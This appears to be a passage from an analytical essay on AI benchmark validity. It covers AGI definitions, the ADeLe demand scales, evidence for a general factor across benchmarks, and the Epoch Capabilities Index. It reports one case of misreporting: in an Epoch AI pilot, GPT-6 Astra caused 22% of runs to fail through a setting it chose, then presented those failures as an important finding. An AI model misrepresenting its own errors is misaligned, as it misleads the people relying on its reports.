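This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrary tasks, because psychologists developed the theory to describe people, long before anyone used it to grade GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, credits the definition because nobody can quietly narrow its list of areas to suit a particular system. It also notes that the definition does not require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. The test therefore covers breadth but does not directly address the open-endedness that makes the second premise difficult.

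Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. One sample question is about who the president of the United States is. They also concede that other weights would be reasonable, so the problem of the lawyer and the radiologist remains.

The single score attracts the most criticism. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets exceptional strength in one area hide having no ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, so they recommend reporting all ten results. People will probably quote the single score anyway, as they did with GLUE.

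A theory of human abilities may not apply to machines at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers should not simply give language models tests designed for people, because it is unclear whether the models' internal processes are comparable to human cognition. A psychologist can draw broad conclusions about a person from a short memory test because a great deal of data supports that connection. Researchers would have to establish the connection separately for language models.

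Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of these problems by specifying tasks instead of offering a dataset. Anyone can check the tasks with the best tests available at the time, and they treat success on any particular dataset as usually necessary but not sufficient. This makes their definition more robust, but for the same reason it is not a counterexample to Raji and colleagues, whose claim was about benchmarks made of data.

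### Rating what each item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a different approach called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), and a 2026 essay by the ADeLe Team summarises the results. The team fixed 18 scales in advance, for abilities such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. Each scale has a written rubric for rating how much of the ability a test item requires. Once every item has been rated, the team runs a model on the items and measures how its success falls as each demand rises. The team can then compare the resulting profile of the model with a new item's ratings to predict whether the model will get that item right.

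The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its builders say it tests. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed the abilities its builders claimed it measured and the abilities it did measure, then calculated what share of all the abilities listed were on both lists. The highest share was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench, and nine of the 14 had no overlap. This supports Raji and colleagues' complaint that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to its contents, although the figures depend on the team's own scales.

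ADeLe also avoids the most serious part of the sampling problem, because it does not try to estimate an average over all tasks. The lawyer and the radiologist no longer need to agree on how to weight tasks. Each can rate the tasks that matter to them and ask whether System A is likely to manage those. The test items need to cover the range of each scale, which is much easier than representing everything people do.

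This approach works only if the predictions are accurate. The team tested them on 15 language models, measuring how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task the model got right than to a randomly chosen task it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Depending on the model, the predictor scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on kinds of task it had already seen, and between 0.73 and 0.85 on kinds it had not seen. The small drop is the best evidence so far that we can use a finite set of items to learn something about tasks outside it.

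The ADeLe Team criticises *A Definition of AGI* for lacking such scales, arguing that a list of abilities cannot predict much without them. The team also reports that the initial choice of abilities matters less than one might think, as long as researchers check it against real results. If so, predictive success could justify a set of tests even when the theory behind it is shaky.

But ADeLe still has some of the museum's limits. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), its items come from a curated collection of public benchmarks, so it inherits some of the choices made by those benchmarks' builders. Success on held-out tasks from the same collection is weaker evidence than success on tasks from elsewhere. The ADeLe Team also acknowledges that the first version dates from March 2025, before much more powerful models and agents appeared, and calls for new versions. A system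 could also fail a task rated low on all 18 scales if the task depends on an ability that none of them measures.

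## Do scores on different benchmarks reveal one general ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues and the ADeLe Team tried to improve on earlier benchmarks by choosing test items more carefully. The psychologist Charles Spearman's work suggests a stronger reply to the parable, that the choice of items hardly matters. In 1904 Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that all the tests drew on a single general ability, which he called *g*. He later argued that, if so, an arbitrary mix of tests can still measure that ability. A battery of vocabulary questions, mental arithmetic and telling musical notes apart is about as unplanned as Grover's museum, but its average score might still measure *g* well.

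This works because averaging tends to cancel out the parts of each score that are specific to one test. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at only 0.4. If two batteries had five tests each and none in common, their averages would still correlate at 0.77. With 20 tests each, they would correlate at 0.93. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research on people in which general factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95.

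If AI systems behave the same way, it matters much less that GLUE's makers picked whatever tasks were available. A collection of benchmarks could measure a general ability without covering everything that ability is useful for. But this reply depends on the assumption that tests nobody has included would correlate with the rest. Researchers can check for correlations among the benchmarks they have, but not among every possible test.

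### How researchers find a general factor

The usual method is principal component analysis. Researchers start with a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each test, and rescale each test's scores to have a variance of 1. The total variance of *k* tests is therefore *k*. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible and is uncorrelated with the first.

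If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*, the best weights are all equal. The plain sum of the scores has variance *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, where the first term comes from the tests themselves and the second from the pairs. The weights divide this by *k*, which leaves 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. As a share of the total variance, the first component explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, their first principal component explains 4.2/5, or 84%, of the variance. At 0.4 it explains 2.6/5, or 52%, and if the tests are uncorrelated it explains 20%. A component can therefore explain half the variance even when the correlations are fairly modest. The share also depends on the number of tests. For two tests that correlate at 0.4 it is 70%, so percentages from collections of different sizes are not directly comparable.

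Factor analysis is a related method meant to separate the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each. To decide how many components or factors to keep with either method, researchers often run the same analysis on random data and keep only those from the real data that are larger than chance would produce.

### The evidence for one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks, sorted into maths, coding, reasoning and other. For each pair, it measured how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models tested on both, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on method swap these two figures.) Some of the correlations are based on very few models, because Epoch AI required only five in common.

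The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 supports Spearman's reply, but it also casts doubt on what the individual benchmarks measure. Cronbach and Meehl wanted a test to correlate strongly with tests of the same thing and weakly with tests of other things. If a maths benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as coding benchmarks do, a high score on it is poor evidence of mathematical ability in particular.

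Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index on this agreement. The index gives each model a single number, which an S-shaped curve for each benchmark converts into an expected score. Each curve has its own difficulty and steepness, and Epoch AI fits the curves and the models' numbers together. The index closely resembles the single skill level that Recht and colleagues sketched for ImageNet. Epoch AI set its arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, but one would expect a high figure because Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

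A larger sample of models gave a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and a comparison with random data did not support keeping a second. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation, it would have to be a little over 0.7 to produce that figure. For people, according to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance.

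Haznitrama and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure one thing are largely redundant. They adapted three tests from neuropsychology to look for something different. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests still correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. But one part, in which the model has to find the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid of pictures, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence. If larger samples confirmed the low correlation, Spearman's reply would not cover at least one dissimilar test.

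### The second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the most similar cases. This may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

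The second component was only borderline statistically significant, but its pattern was recognisable. It gave positive weights to benchmarks that test agents on tasks such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to two visual benchmarks and a set of very hard maths problems. When the author showed the component to a colleague, the colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

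A similar division persists among newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate indices for maths and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 for maths, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. These differences are small, and Epoch AI refits the scale as new scores arrive. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164 on the general index.

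### Why the scores might rise together

A first component summarises correlations without identifying their cause. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading scores, arithmetic scores and long-jump distances would all correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. The correlation between reading and the long jump wouldn't show that they draw on the same ability, and it would mostly disappear in a class of ten-year-olds.

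A model's release date plays much the same role as a child's age. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, and some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer estimated how much this matters, using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component still explained 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Release date therefore accounts for part of the general factor but probably not most of it, although a straight line would miss any sudden jumps in progress.

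Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 on. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to test statistically. In a slightly better comparison, with five benchmarks and two groups of seven models, the share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in mid-2024.

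Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as companies tried different approaches instead of simply building bigger models. That is plausible, but the benchmarks were also becoming easier for the models. When most models score close to 100% on school arithmetic, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks. The general factor would then appear to weaken even if the models' abilities were as closely linked as before.

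Krakauer also argues that, beneath the general factor, models gain in one area at the expense of another. As evidence, he reports that seven of the ten correlations turned negative once the first component was removed, with an average of −0.24. But removing what the tests share produces negative correlations even without a trade-off, because the remainders must offset one another. With *k* equally correlated tests, every remaining correlation is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.

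### Model size

Bigger models usually do better on most tests, so size may also explain why scores on different tests rise together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns examined 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks, which ranged from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore seems to explain some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

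Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. A standard factor analysis of the scores produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes the size of the AI models as a cause of ability, produced two large factors that explained 41% and 36%.

However, this model differs from the standard one in two ways. Kearns added size and also converted the scores to a scale that stretches out differences near the top and near the level of guessing. (Ignoring guessing, the step from 98% to 99% on this scale is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%.) Kearns also ran a version with the new scale but without size. Its two largest factors had 41% and 37%, almost the same split as with size, so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

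Even if the scores really do split into two factors, a general ability could still underlie both. Kearns's method allows the factors to correlate, and both were related to model size. Psychologists describe human abilities in this way, with a general factor, *g*, above several broad abilities.

Controlling for size can also hide a general ability. If larger networks are better at nearly everything because their size gives them more general ability, then subtracting the effect of size also subtracts the effect of the ability it produces. Similarly, subtracting the effect of training from athletes' race times would make fitness seem to explain very little.

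### One ability or many projects?

Two other possible causes are harder to measure. Krakauer notes that language models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share strengths and gaps. Developers also know which benchmarks people will look at, and Epoch AI acknowledges that companies can optimise for particular ones, which would make its index overstate what some models can do.

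Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two extreme worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability.

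In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate without a single general ability if they drew on overlapping sets of smaller ones. Suppose there are 100 independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills and correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component of five such tests would then explain about 60% of the variance, even though there is no general ability behind it.

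The cause of the correlations matters for the claim that Raji and colleagues attack, which is about tasks outside the benchmarks, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict scores on next month's benchmark. In the deep world, but not in the contingent one, a high general score is a reason to expect success on a task that no developer has thought about. In the contingent world, the correlations may hold only for abilities that somebody has paid to develop.

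Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such training might also improve performance on other tasks. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

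### Does the general score predict real work?

Another approach is to compare the index with an outside standard, as the licensing authority in the driving example could do with crash records. Epoch AI made such a standard by having its staff give models some of their own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The staff grade the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

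In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Their nearly equal places on the index would lead one to expect similar scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count 65% as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

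Epoch AI later tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. The index can therefore rank models without showing whether any of them is good enough for the job.

Even if there is a strong general factor, two models that tie on the index could differ widely on work tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that scores on the work tasks correlate with the index at 0.8 and have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models. Among models with the same index value, the standard deviation would still be 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. An index can therefore clearly separate the models of 2023 from those of 2026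 and still be nearly useless for choosing between this month's two leaders.

The result also depends on which fields the tasks come from. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, built a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields including chip design, biology, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but calls it bad at software engineering. The overall winner may therefore be a poor choice for a company that mainly writes software. Neither SemiAnalysis's tasks nor Epoch AI's are a random sample of all work.

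Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from Epoch AI's test because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks when models master them, average scores will stay low however much the models improve. The test would still be useful for comparing models at one time, but not for measuring progress over several years.

### Right once or right every time

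An average can also hide how dependable a system is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

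Part of this is simple probability. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore isn't evidence of a missing ability, but it matters more to anyone who wants to leave a system running unattended, and a single general score doesn't show it.

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Bowman's warning about tests built from failures applies here, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But the filter was fairly mild. One failure by the weakest model was enough to keep a question, and the best models still got nearly all the kept questions right on a single try.

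The exam does not test Spearman's claim directly, because models that score well on ordinary benchmarks could also be the most consistent. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text and symbols. The picture puzzles that barely correlated with ordinary benchmarks also involved vision, as did two of the benchmarks that separated Claude from OpenAI's models. Each result is weak evidence by itself, but together they suggest that visual ability is partly separate from whatever most language-model benchmarks share.
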